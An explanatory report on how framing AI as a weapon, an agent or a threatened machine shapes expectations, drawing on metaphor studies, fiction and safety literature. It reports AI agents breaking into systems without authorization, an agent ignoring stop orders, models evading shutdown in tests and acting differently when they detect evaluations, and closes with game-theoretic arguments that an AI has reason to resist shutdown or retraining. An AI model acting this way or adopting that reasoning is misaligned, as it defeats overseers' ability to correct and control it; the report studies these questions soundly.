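# AI as Weapon or Threat: How Fears of Misuse and of Machines Acting Alone Shape Public Expectations

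## What it means to call AI a weapon or a threat

The debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train these systems on very large amounts of text, code and images, and the systems can then write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other software. Politicians, journalists and engineers often call them a weapon or a threat. These two words cover at least three different accounts of how AI would cause harm, and public debate shifts between them. In August 2026 *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, a press review in The Week, quoted one researcher on AI's "first felony", a columnist who compared AI to nuclear fission, and a report that Chinese officials feared one model's use as "an offensive weapon". The word "felony" implies that the AI itself is the culprit, whereas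 fission and weapons need someone to use them.

### Three pictures of how AI could do harm

When AI is seen as a weapon, the harm comes from a person who uses it to hurt others. According to The Indian Express's *After incidents involving AI agents, are companies facing a new kind of cybersecurity threat?*, computer security long rested on the assumption that attackers were humans with intent and that AI was at most one of their tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sums up the driver of this risk as "The user is an adversary". In this sense, "weapon" covers not only armaments such as military drones but also a chatbot that a fraudster uses to deceive people.

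Blame then falls on the user, and perhaps also on a developer who carelessly released a dangerous ability. Prevention means keeping the ability from people who would misuse it, or limiting the damage they can do. Shah and colleagues propose that developers test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, restrict the riskiest functions to vetted customers and guard the model's files against theft. They also propose using AI to repair weak points in vital infrastructure before attackers reach them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up, points out in its *Preliminary Report* that several of these measures stop working once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can withdraw access afterwards.

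In the agent picture, the harm comes from the AI system itself rather than from a malicious user. The system pursues an aim that nobody meant it to have, or uses methods that nobody would have approved. Shah and colleagues call the driver of this risk "The AI is an adversary", but their definition does not require malice. They count a system as misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias left by training.

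Such aims can arise from ordinary training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system passed it by and went to the old location. While the coin stayed in one place, researchers could not tell from the system's success whether it had learned to seek the coin or the location. The reward used in training can also cause problems. In another experiment the report cites, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing the people that the answers were correct without becoming better at producing correct ones.

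The user may be blameless in such a case, so responsibility shifts to those who trained the system, tested it or connected it to things it could damage. The Indian Express's *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports the views of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that companies should answer for harm their systems cause even when nobody intended it. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told the same newspaper that companies describe their systems in whichever way suits them. She said they present a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a mere tool in the hands of a customer who ignored the instructions when the harm is mundane.

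Vetting customers does little good when the customer is honest. Shah and colleagues propose two defences against misalignment. Developers try to train the system not to pursue the wrong aims and, in case that fails, they also restrict its access and monitor it closely, as a firm would with an employee it cannot trust. Plain mistakes need neither defence, because they involve no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such cases.

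A third picture, common in film and fiction, is of a machine that attacks people because it sees them as a danger to itself, above all because they can switch it off. This motive distinguishes it from the agent picture, in which a system with some other aim might harm people because they are in its way, or as a side effect.

Blame is harder to place here. The machine attacks, but people share some of the guilt, either because they threatened it or because they built something that tries to preserve itself. One remedy is to build systems that do not protect themselves, and Bengio and colleagues mention research on keeping AI systems responsive to human oversight, which would include accepting a shutdown. Someone who accepts this picture might also conclude that people should stop threatening the machine. That advice conflicts with the agent picture, in which tighter restraint makes everyone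 safer, because restraint could provoke a machine that treats it as an attack.

Evidence for this motive is thin. The closest comes from laboratory tests in which, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. But any system with an unfinished task has a reason to keep running, whether or not it represents humans as a danger. Bengio and colleagues explain that a misaligned system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal, so the laboratory results fit the agent picture at least as well. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge University researcher cited by The Indian Express, would be cautious even about that reading, because he argues that words such as "scheming" and "rogue" bring in assumptions about intention that the behaviour may not establish.

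Confusing AI as a weapon with AI as a threat can do practical harm, because a remedy for one danger may worsen the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) conclude that future AI agents with general intelligence would be dangerous whether or not they were aligned. Misaligned agents might cause harm themselves, and people might misuse aligned ones, since a system that faithfully carries out its user's wishes would do so for a terrorist too. They think developers could in principle align AI without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do increase it. A single case can also involve both dangers. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle its own files out of the developer's computers, and they would apply the remedies for both.

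### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, gives the example of flights to Bengaluru in The New Indian Express's *Rogue AI more about man than machine*. A conventional system finds the flights, while an agent compares them, chooses one and books it. An agent need not have aims of its own, though the name can suggest that it does. It may do only what its user asked, and a burglar can use one as a weapon.

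*Dual use* has two senses. In export law, it describes goods, software and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses, such as a thermal camera that can find draughts in a house or soldiers in the dark. In discussions of science, it more often describes anything that can do both good and harm, and Bengio and colleagues define dual-use science along these lines. A locksmith's course, for example, teaches most of what a burglar needs. The distinction between civilian and military uses does not always match the one between good and harm. Fraud with a cloned voice is a harmful civilian use of AI, and planning ambulance routes for an army is a military use that few people would object to. Good and harmful uses are especially closely linked in computer security, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder repairs it or exploits it. The Independent International Scientific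 Panel on AI describes how an AI model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

*Misuse* means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally, as when a scammer has a chatbot write letters that appear to come from his victim's bank. Bengio and colleagues call it malicious use. If a patient falls ill after trusting a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose, AI has contributed to the harm, but this isn't misuse because nobody intended the harm.

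*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The New Indian Express gives the example of an agent that is told to cut the cost of running a company's computers and shuts down machines the company needs. The company wanted the savings but not the method, so a definition that covered only ends would miss this case. Much of the current argument depends on whether the definition also covers means. Narayanan and Kapoor, as The Indian Express reports, stress that the agents in the incidents of 2026 were still trying to complete tasks that people had set them, and that there is little evidence so far of persistent goals of their own. Those agents were still misaligned under the wider definition, but they lend much less support to the idea of a machine with its own agenda.

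*Loss of control* is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) recounts a small example. An agent emptied the inbox of Summer Yue, who heads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. It ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone and kept going until she reached her computer. Loss of control can result from misuse as well as misalignment because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, someone could design or instruct a system to escape human control.

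Experts define "loss of control" differently. The UN's scientific panel uses roughly the definition just given. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for far graver cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the disagreement over whether control has already been lost is therefore about definitions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, as quoted in the Hindustan Times's *'Significant loss of control'*. Narayanan and Kapoor look at much the same incidents but don't draw that conclusion, noting that humans could still intervene. They also disagree with Russell about how much can be inferred from today's failures about more capable systems.

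An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually run before release. For example, bank staff might pose as customers to see whether a new chatbot will give away account details. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a system can break into a computer, and others measure tendency, such as whether it will do so unasked. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests and that some behave differently when they do, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

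In this report, a *metaphor* is any description of one thing in terms of another, including an analogy. Metaphors can lead people to apply their beliefs about one thing to the other. Calling a harmful program a "virus", for instance, leads computer users to think of infection and hygiene. UN News (2026) reported a more loaded metaphor from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who said that developers without a grasp of ethical and social principles risked creating "Frankenstein's monster". People who accept this comparison are likely to also believe that the developers are reckless and that their creation will turn on them.

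A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. One newspaper may blame a run of pedestrian deaths on reckless drivers, while another may blame the same deaths on badly lit streets. Neither needs a metaphor, though a metaphor can convey a whole frame. Each of the three pictures of AI works as a frame because each implies a different culprit and remedy.

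### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 there were new cases of people using AI as a weapon and of AI acting on its own, some of them in the same month. In early July, an attacker with suspected links to China used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems, according to Il Foglio. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that criminals were also using AI in cyberattacks. Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By October, Google, Meta and Anthropic had also acknowledged that their models had reached real computer systems without authorization during research or tests, as Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reported. Expert assessments changed within months. In February, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of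 control. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that in September Bengio, who had chaired that review and now co-chaired the UN panel, said a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had "all three" come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, however, and it gave two possible explanations for the Hugging Face breach. Its default explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

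Those readings require different fixes, and people have to interpret such events using the picture of AI they already have. How does picturing AI as a weapon, an agent or a threatened machine affect what people expect of it? And how can anyone tell which picture fits when a particular system has done harm or seems about to?

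## How a comparison changes what people expect of AI

People who hear AI called a weapon can apply what they know about weapons to it without knowing anything about AI. This makes comparisons useful, but it can also make them misleading.

### How a metaphor works

Researchers who study metaphor call the familiar thing the *source* and the thing the speaker wants to explain the *target*. In "AI is a weapon", weapons are the source and AI is the target. An *entailment* is a conclusion people draw about the target from what they know of the source. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of metaphors for vaccines, takes an example from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which people who think of an argument as a war will suppose the point of arguing is to win.

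The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping explains how people get from the source to the entailments. Teachers, for example, often compare an electric circuit to water in pipes. A pupil first pairs the water with the current, the pump with the battery, and a narrow stretch of pipe with a resistor. She then notices that the parts relate to each other in the same way on both sides, since a narrow pipe reduces the flow of water much as a resistor reduces the current. Finally, she carries over something she knows only about the water. Because a stronger pump pushes more water through the pipe, she expects a stronger battery to push more current through the wire. People mostly transfer relations, especially cause and effect, and leave behind surface features such as wetness.

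People can reach different conclusions about the same thing when they compare it to different things. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) cites earlier work in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they pictured it as flowing water or a teeming crowd.

When someone compares AI to a gun, the AI system is the gun and its user is the shooter. The comparison fits a fraudster who makes a chatbot write a fake letter from a bank, as a shooter makes a gun go off. Because a gun in a locked cabinet is harmless, the listener may conclude that an AI system is also harmless as long as nobody uses it to hurt anyone, without having checked whether this is true of AI.

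The table below covers four comparisons in this way. The middle columns list what each comparison leads people to expect, which may or may not be true of AI.

| AI as | Implied cause of harm | Responsible party | Remedy | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun | A person decides to hurt someone | The user, and perhaps a careless seller | Licences, background checks, safe storage | A gun never acts on its own, but an AI agent can take steps that no user asked for. |
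| A nuclear weapon | A government attacks, or loses control of its arsenal | Political and military leaders | Treaties, inspections, guarded stocks of material | Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, but anyone can copy a published AI model. Ordinary people also use AI every day for harmless work. |
| A dangerous animal | Instinct, especially in an animal that is frightened or badly handled | The owner or keeper | Cages, leashes, training | Nobody designed a wolf's instincts, but companies choose how to train an AI system. A wolf also cannot write software. |
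| A disloyal employee | Private interests that conflict with the employer's | The employee, and managers who failed to supervise | Vetting, limited access, monitoring, dismissal | An AI system has no salary or career to lose, so dismissal may not deter it. Thousands of copies can also work at once. |

Comparing AI to a gun and comparing it to a nuclear weapon both treat it as a weapon, but they suggest very different policies, since gun laws deal with individual buyers and nuclear treaties deal with states. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, compiled by Matthijs Maas, lists the two separately for a similar reason. According to Maas, calling AI a weapon in civilian life draws attention to its spread, the difficulty of tracing attacks, and terrorism, while comparing it to nuclear arms draws attention to races between states.

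Comparing AI to an employee treats it as an agent. The animal comparison is harder to classify, because a dog that bites out of fear resembles a machine that attacks people who threaten it. Maas notes that people who think of AI systems as animals may also ask whether the systems deserve empathy or protection from abuse, a question that does not arise with weapons.

### The beast and virus experiments

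The best-known experiments on how far a metaphor changes opinions concern crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. Later in the report, crime was either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders who did not know which version a student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police and building jails, and reform, such as looking for root causes and improving schools. Enforcement was proposed by 74% of the students who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus.

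Four further experiments, with people recruited online, tested what produced the difference. In one, the two versions differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was nearly as large, at 71% to 54%. In another, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. This time the gap disappeared, so just thinking of beasts does not seem to be enough. When participants chose one of four issues to investigate, 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. That gap also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor influences how people interpret what they read after it.

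When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% to 15% of participants named the metaphor. In the first experiment, most pointed to the crime figures. In later experiments, reported in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the metaphors affected even people who could not remember them.

Cohen's *w*, a common measure of such differences, was between 0.16 and 0.18 in the three 2011 experiments in which the metaphor made a difference. A value of 0.1 counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. Thibodeau and Boroditsky present the effect as strong because the metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other participants by only about 8. But they took the metaphor figure from two experiments in which the metaphor had worked, and the 8-point difference they compared it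 with is small.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) pointed out that the original studies had no neutral version and did not record what people thought before reading the report. Even the one-word version contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that could support either reading. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and versions without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, participants ranked five policies before and after reading.

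The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. The metaphor made no difference in any of them. In the largest, support for enforcement averaged 1.05 among readers of the beast version and 1.09 among readers of the virus version, on a scale from 0 to 2. The gap is in the opposite direction from the one predicted, but it is small enough to be chance. Whichever version people read, reading about crime raised average support for enforcement, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment. Steen and colleagues concede that their first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, which is why they ran the fourth.

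Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to understand one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. People had earlier rated these programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but a new group rated them at 37. When they counted the policy as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a metaphor effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment as well. They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because it is less vivid.

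Reclassifying answers after another team has found no effect is a weak way to defend a result, since some classification will often produce a difference. It has some justification here because Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already doubted that policy in their 2013 paper and had left it out of some experiments. They also ran a new experiment with 521 participants that offered only two policies, police patrols and school reform, and again reported an effect.

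*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) independently repeated the first crime experiment with 115 people, with mixed results. Those who read crime described as a beast proposed enforcement more often, but the difference was statistically significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction alone, and only when the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally were left out. Under the original coding, the difference was not significant.

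These studies support a small effect at most. In the original experiments, the choice of metaphor changed the answers of about one reader in six, and the independent teams found a fragile effect or none. In the first two experiments, most readers of the virus version still wanted enforcement.

Metaphors might influence people's views of AI more than their views of crime. Steen and colleagues mention a hypothesis that metaphors affect people only when they are needed to understand the subject, and most people need less help to understand crime than AI. The crime experiments cannot settle this, but experiments with news texts and campaign messages about AI test it more directly.

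### What Americans compared AI to

People also come up with their own metaphors, which give some idea of what they expect of AI before anyone tries to persuade them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people through an online panel in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After exclusions, including 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, 11,790 valid metaphors remained.

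Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand until they agreed on 20 dominant metaphors. These cover about 90% of the answers.

| Share of answers | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 10% each | Tool; brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 8% each | Assistant; robot |
| 7% | Computer |
| 5% each | Library; force that shapes the future |
| 4% each | Genie; mirror; child |
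| 3% each | Synthesizer (something that combines materials, like a painter or a chef); teacher |
| 2% each | Friend; life form; animal; unexplored realm |
| 1% each | God; figure from folklore |
| 0.5% | Thief |

This list includes no weapon. The only plainly hostile entry is the thief, with 57 answers, and those people mostly had plagiarism and lost jobs in mind. Other categories include some menacing answers. The researchers counted one person's comparison of AI to the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, under "robot", and another's to a tame wolf under "animal". The published shares don't show how many such answers there were, but they were too few or too varied to form a separate category.

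This does not mean that few Americans feared AI. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and people who fear what AI might do could still answer that it works like a calculator. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of the 20 categories. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show how people described AI after AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each metaphor treated AI as human. They used a language model that predicts missing words. For the answer "AI is a teacher", they removed "AI" and compared how likely the model was to fill the gap with "he" or "she" and how likely it was to choose "it":

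$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

Suppose that for "teacher", the model gives "he" a probability of 0.40, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.02. The combined probability of "he" and "she" is 30 times that of "it", so the logarithm of the ratio is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. For "calculator", the model would be far more likely to predict "it", which puts the score below zero. The method is quick and consistent, but it measures how people usually write about teachers and calculators, not what they believe about AI. Someone who calls AI a thief may not believe that it has a mind, even if "thief" scores as human-like.

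The researchers scored each answer for warmth and competence by comparing its meaning with lists of words that people associate with being warm or cold, capable or incapable. On average, every dominant metaphor scored as warm and competent except "thief", which was competent but cold. Individual scores can be odd, as when "It grinds my gears" counted as warm and a comparison of AI to a "forever friend" counted as cold. The averages over thousands of answers are more reliable than any single score.

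Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends, assistants, children, robots and gods, and less often to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers. The comparisons shifted from a tool, which the weapon picture depends on, towards something more like a person, which the agent picture requires, though people usually had a helpful person in mind.

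The metaphors were also associated with trust. Age, gender, race and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI in future, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less than their other answers would predict, while people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Older people and people of colour gave more human-like metaphors and trusted AI more. Women also gave more human-like metaphors but trusted it less, so human-likeness alone does not produce trust.

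A person might trust AI because she thinks of it as a friend, or she might call it a friend because it has served her well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show which explanation is right, since they surveyed different people each month and did not assign metaphors at random. They also asked about trust after asking for the metaphor, and writing "thief" may have put some people in a distrustful mood.

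### From metaphors to policy

Metaphors may have only a small effect on an individual reader, but they can also influence policy through the people who write and apply the rules. In his survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas describes five stages at which this can happen.

The first stage is invention. In the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its electric car, describing the electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested. The second stage is research, because a metaphor can attract one discipline and not another. Legal scholars, for instance, became more willing to study software once people compared code to legal text. The third stage is the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines won support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

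At the fourth stage, a metaphor affects which policies officials consider. If they see AI as a product, product safety law seems the obvious way to regulate it, though Maas notes that such law may neglect dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. At the fifth stage, the metaphor affects legislation and court rulings. An American statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court might extend some of this protection to a chatbot if it accepts a comparison to a search engine, or hold the company liable for what the chatbot writes if it doesn't. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

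The evidence is uneven across these stages. Most of it comes from historical cases where a metaphor accompanied a decision that may have had other causes. For example, governments may have resisted a ban on killer robots because they expected such weapons to be more useful than blinding lasers. The evidence is most convincing for courts, because judges in many countries openly decide new disputes by comparing them with old ones, so a comparison can be part of the stated reason for a ruling.

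### Whether an analogy can be wrong

Maas does not recommend any of his 55 analogies over the others. He writes that, in some sense, an analogy "cannot be 'wrong,' only more tenuous and more or less suitable" for a given purpose or set of values. This is true of a comparison on its own, because any two things are alike in some respect, so nothing could refute the statement that AI is like a gun.

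But people draw conclusions from analogies, and those conclusions can be false. Someone who takes the comparison of AI to a gun seriously will expect that nobody gets hurt unless a user wants it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an OpenAI test are evidence against that. Maas's own survey includes a warning that some analogies mislead because they imply characteristics that do not exist. Such an analogy seems wrong, at least on that point.

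One of his legal examples has the same problem. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators called these systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics replied that the systems store no such copies and suggested comparing them to an inspector who measures every artwork. Each comparison helps the side that uses it, but whether the copies exist is a question of fact, and the plaintiffs' argument partly depends on the answer. People who favour publishing AI research that criminals could misuse sometimes draw a comparison that may have a similar problem. They point to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair it. Maas points out that the human weaknesses AI can exploit may be much harder to "patch". If so, the comparison is a poor guide to whether such research should be published,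 even if it helps the case for openness.

Whether a metaphor is suitable also depends on whose purpose it serves. "Mere tool" suits the lawyers of a company whose system has done harm. Maas would presumably answer that he wants a better process for choosing metaphors. He suggests asking which features a metaphor brings out, which it hides and what follows from hiding them. These are good questions, particularly when several comparisons are accurate and people disagree about which features matter most, but people also need to ask whether the metaphor's conclusions are true in the case at hand. If a thief orders an AI agent to break into a bank's computers, it is fair to compare the agent to a gun. If the agent breaks in during a task that gave it no reason to, a disloyal employee is a closer comparison, although it implies a private motive that the agent may not have.

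## Stories in which people and machines threaten each other

In fiction, the machine usually has a motive of its own. In a common plot, it attacks because people might destroy or enslave it. Three famous versions of this plot differ in what the machine wants, what people do first and what starts the killing.

### Three versions of the plot

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a company sells artificial workers made of living matter as cheap labour, and governments buy them as soldiers. Helena, the wife of the company's director, persuades one of its scientists to make some of the robots more like people. One of these, Radius, wants to be a master, so he refuses to take orders and tells Helena to have him destroyed. The robots eventually kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. People have wronged the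 robots by enslaving them, and the scientist's changes make the robots resent it, but fear of destruction has little to do with the revolt.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship and wants its mission to succeed. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. It then kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and tries to keep the surviving astronaut out of the ship. HAL tells him that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL also thinks of disconnection as death, so it acts to protect both the mission and itself.

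In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a computer network in charge of American defences, came to see all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. He doesn't mention anyone threatening it first, but in *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. It then launches missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. This is the only one of the three stories in which self-defence is the whole motive.

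Isaac Asimov called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", and he wrote many of his robot stories against it. His robots obey built-in laws. The third law tells a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with obeying people or keeping them from harm, so a robot that followed the laws would let its owner switch it off. But the laws were never an engineering proposal. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, points out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that there would be no story if the laws worked perfectly.

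### Hopes, fears and a British survey

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing each other. The fourth hope is for power over others, matched by the fear that the machines providing it will turn on their owners. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explained that the hopes and fears come together because a machine able to do what people hope for would need enough autonomy to choose not to do it. It might also refuse without attacking anyone. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the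 supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* stops helping people win wars because it considers war illogical.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured how familiar and frightening these ideas were with an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The 85% who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and fear, rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and then rated how likely it was to come true. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

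| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
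| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

More people were concerned than excited about six of the eight narratives in the survey, including two that Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. One of these was dominance, which the survey described as smarter weapons that strengthen "our" military. Cave and colleagues suggest that people may not identify with their own military or may object to machines that kill. More respondents expected AI weapons than an uprising, but more were concerned about an uprising.

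The uprising figures don't show how many people believed in the film plot. People read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of an attack, a threat or a machine defending itself. Someone who expected computers to make most important decisions peacefully could have called this likely. The survey also doesn't show that the fear came from films. When 622 respondents explained AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Films might still have influenced people who didn't mention them, and Cave and colleagues recommend asking people directly where their ideas came from.

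### Fear as a reason to strike first

Nuclear strategists in the 1950s studied a similar situation, but without machines that had motives. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted, because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. The table below uses invented numbers for a case in which people and a machine each decide whether to wait or strike. The first number in each cell is the machine's payoff.

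| | People wait | People strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Machine strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both sides do best if nobody strikes. But being caught waiting is the worst outcome, so each side's choice depends on $p$, the probability it gives to a strike by the other:

$$\text{waiting} = 10(1-p), \qquad \text{striking} = 8(1-p) + 4p$$

Waiting is better as long as $p$ is below one third. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the machine will strike for reasons of its own, such as a fault. Waiting is then worth 8 to them and striking 7.2, so they wait. Now suppose they also think there is a 25% chance that a machine with no such reason will strike because it is afraid of them. The total probability rises to 40%, which makes waiting worth 6 and striking 6.4, so they strike. The machine can reason about people in the same way, so a war can start even if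 neither side hates the other or would gain anything from it.

The spiral can be avoided, however. If each side knew the other's payoffs and knew that both put the chance of a strike at 20%, both could safely wait. Fear grows when they are unsure of each other's beliefs, and false alarms add to it. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling notes that a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse, and that for a given expenditure, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A machine watching for signs that it was about to be shut down would face the same trade-off.

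One remedy is to make being hit first less disastrous. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to be launched at the first alarm. In the table, raising the payoff for being caught waiting from 0 to 4 makes waiting better unless the other side is certain to strike. People might get some of this effect with an AI system by storing its files after a shutdown instead of deleting them, but this would help only if the system cared about being restarted and believed it would be.

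### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

In Schelling's problem, a side that trusted the other would leave it alone. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a harsher game, in which a side gains by attacking even a peaceful opponent. The paper considers future AI systems of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and whose goals differ from their owners'. Under current law such a system is property. A company has good reason to replace it, because any computing power the system uses for its own goals is wasted from the company's point of view. The system has reason to prevent its replacement, and to expect the government to take the company's side.

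Salib and Goldstein use "attack" broadly. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, which software companies would consider routine maintenance. An AI attack is anything that might stop people from pursuing their goals. Each side can instead ignore the other. Again, the AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
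| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

According to Salib and Goldstein, threats of punishment don't help because the AI already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help by reducing what the AI loses by obeying. But people could withdraw the right later, and whether it works depends heavily on the payoffs. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right produces peace. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with less than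 the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it.

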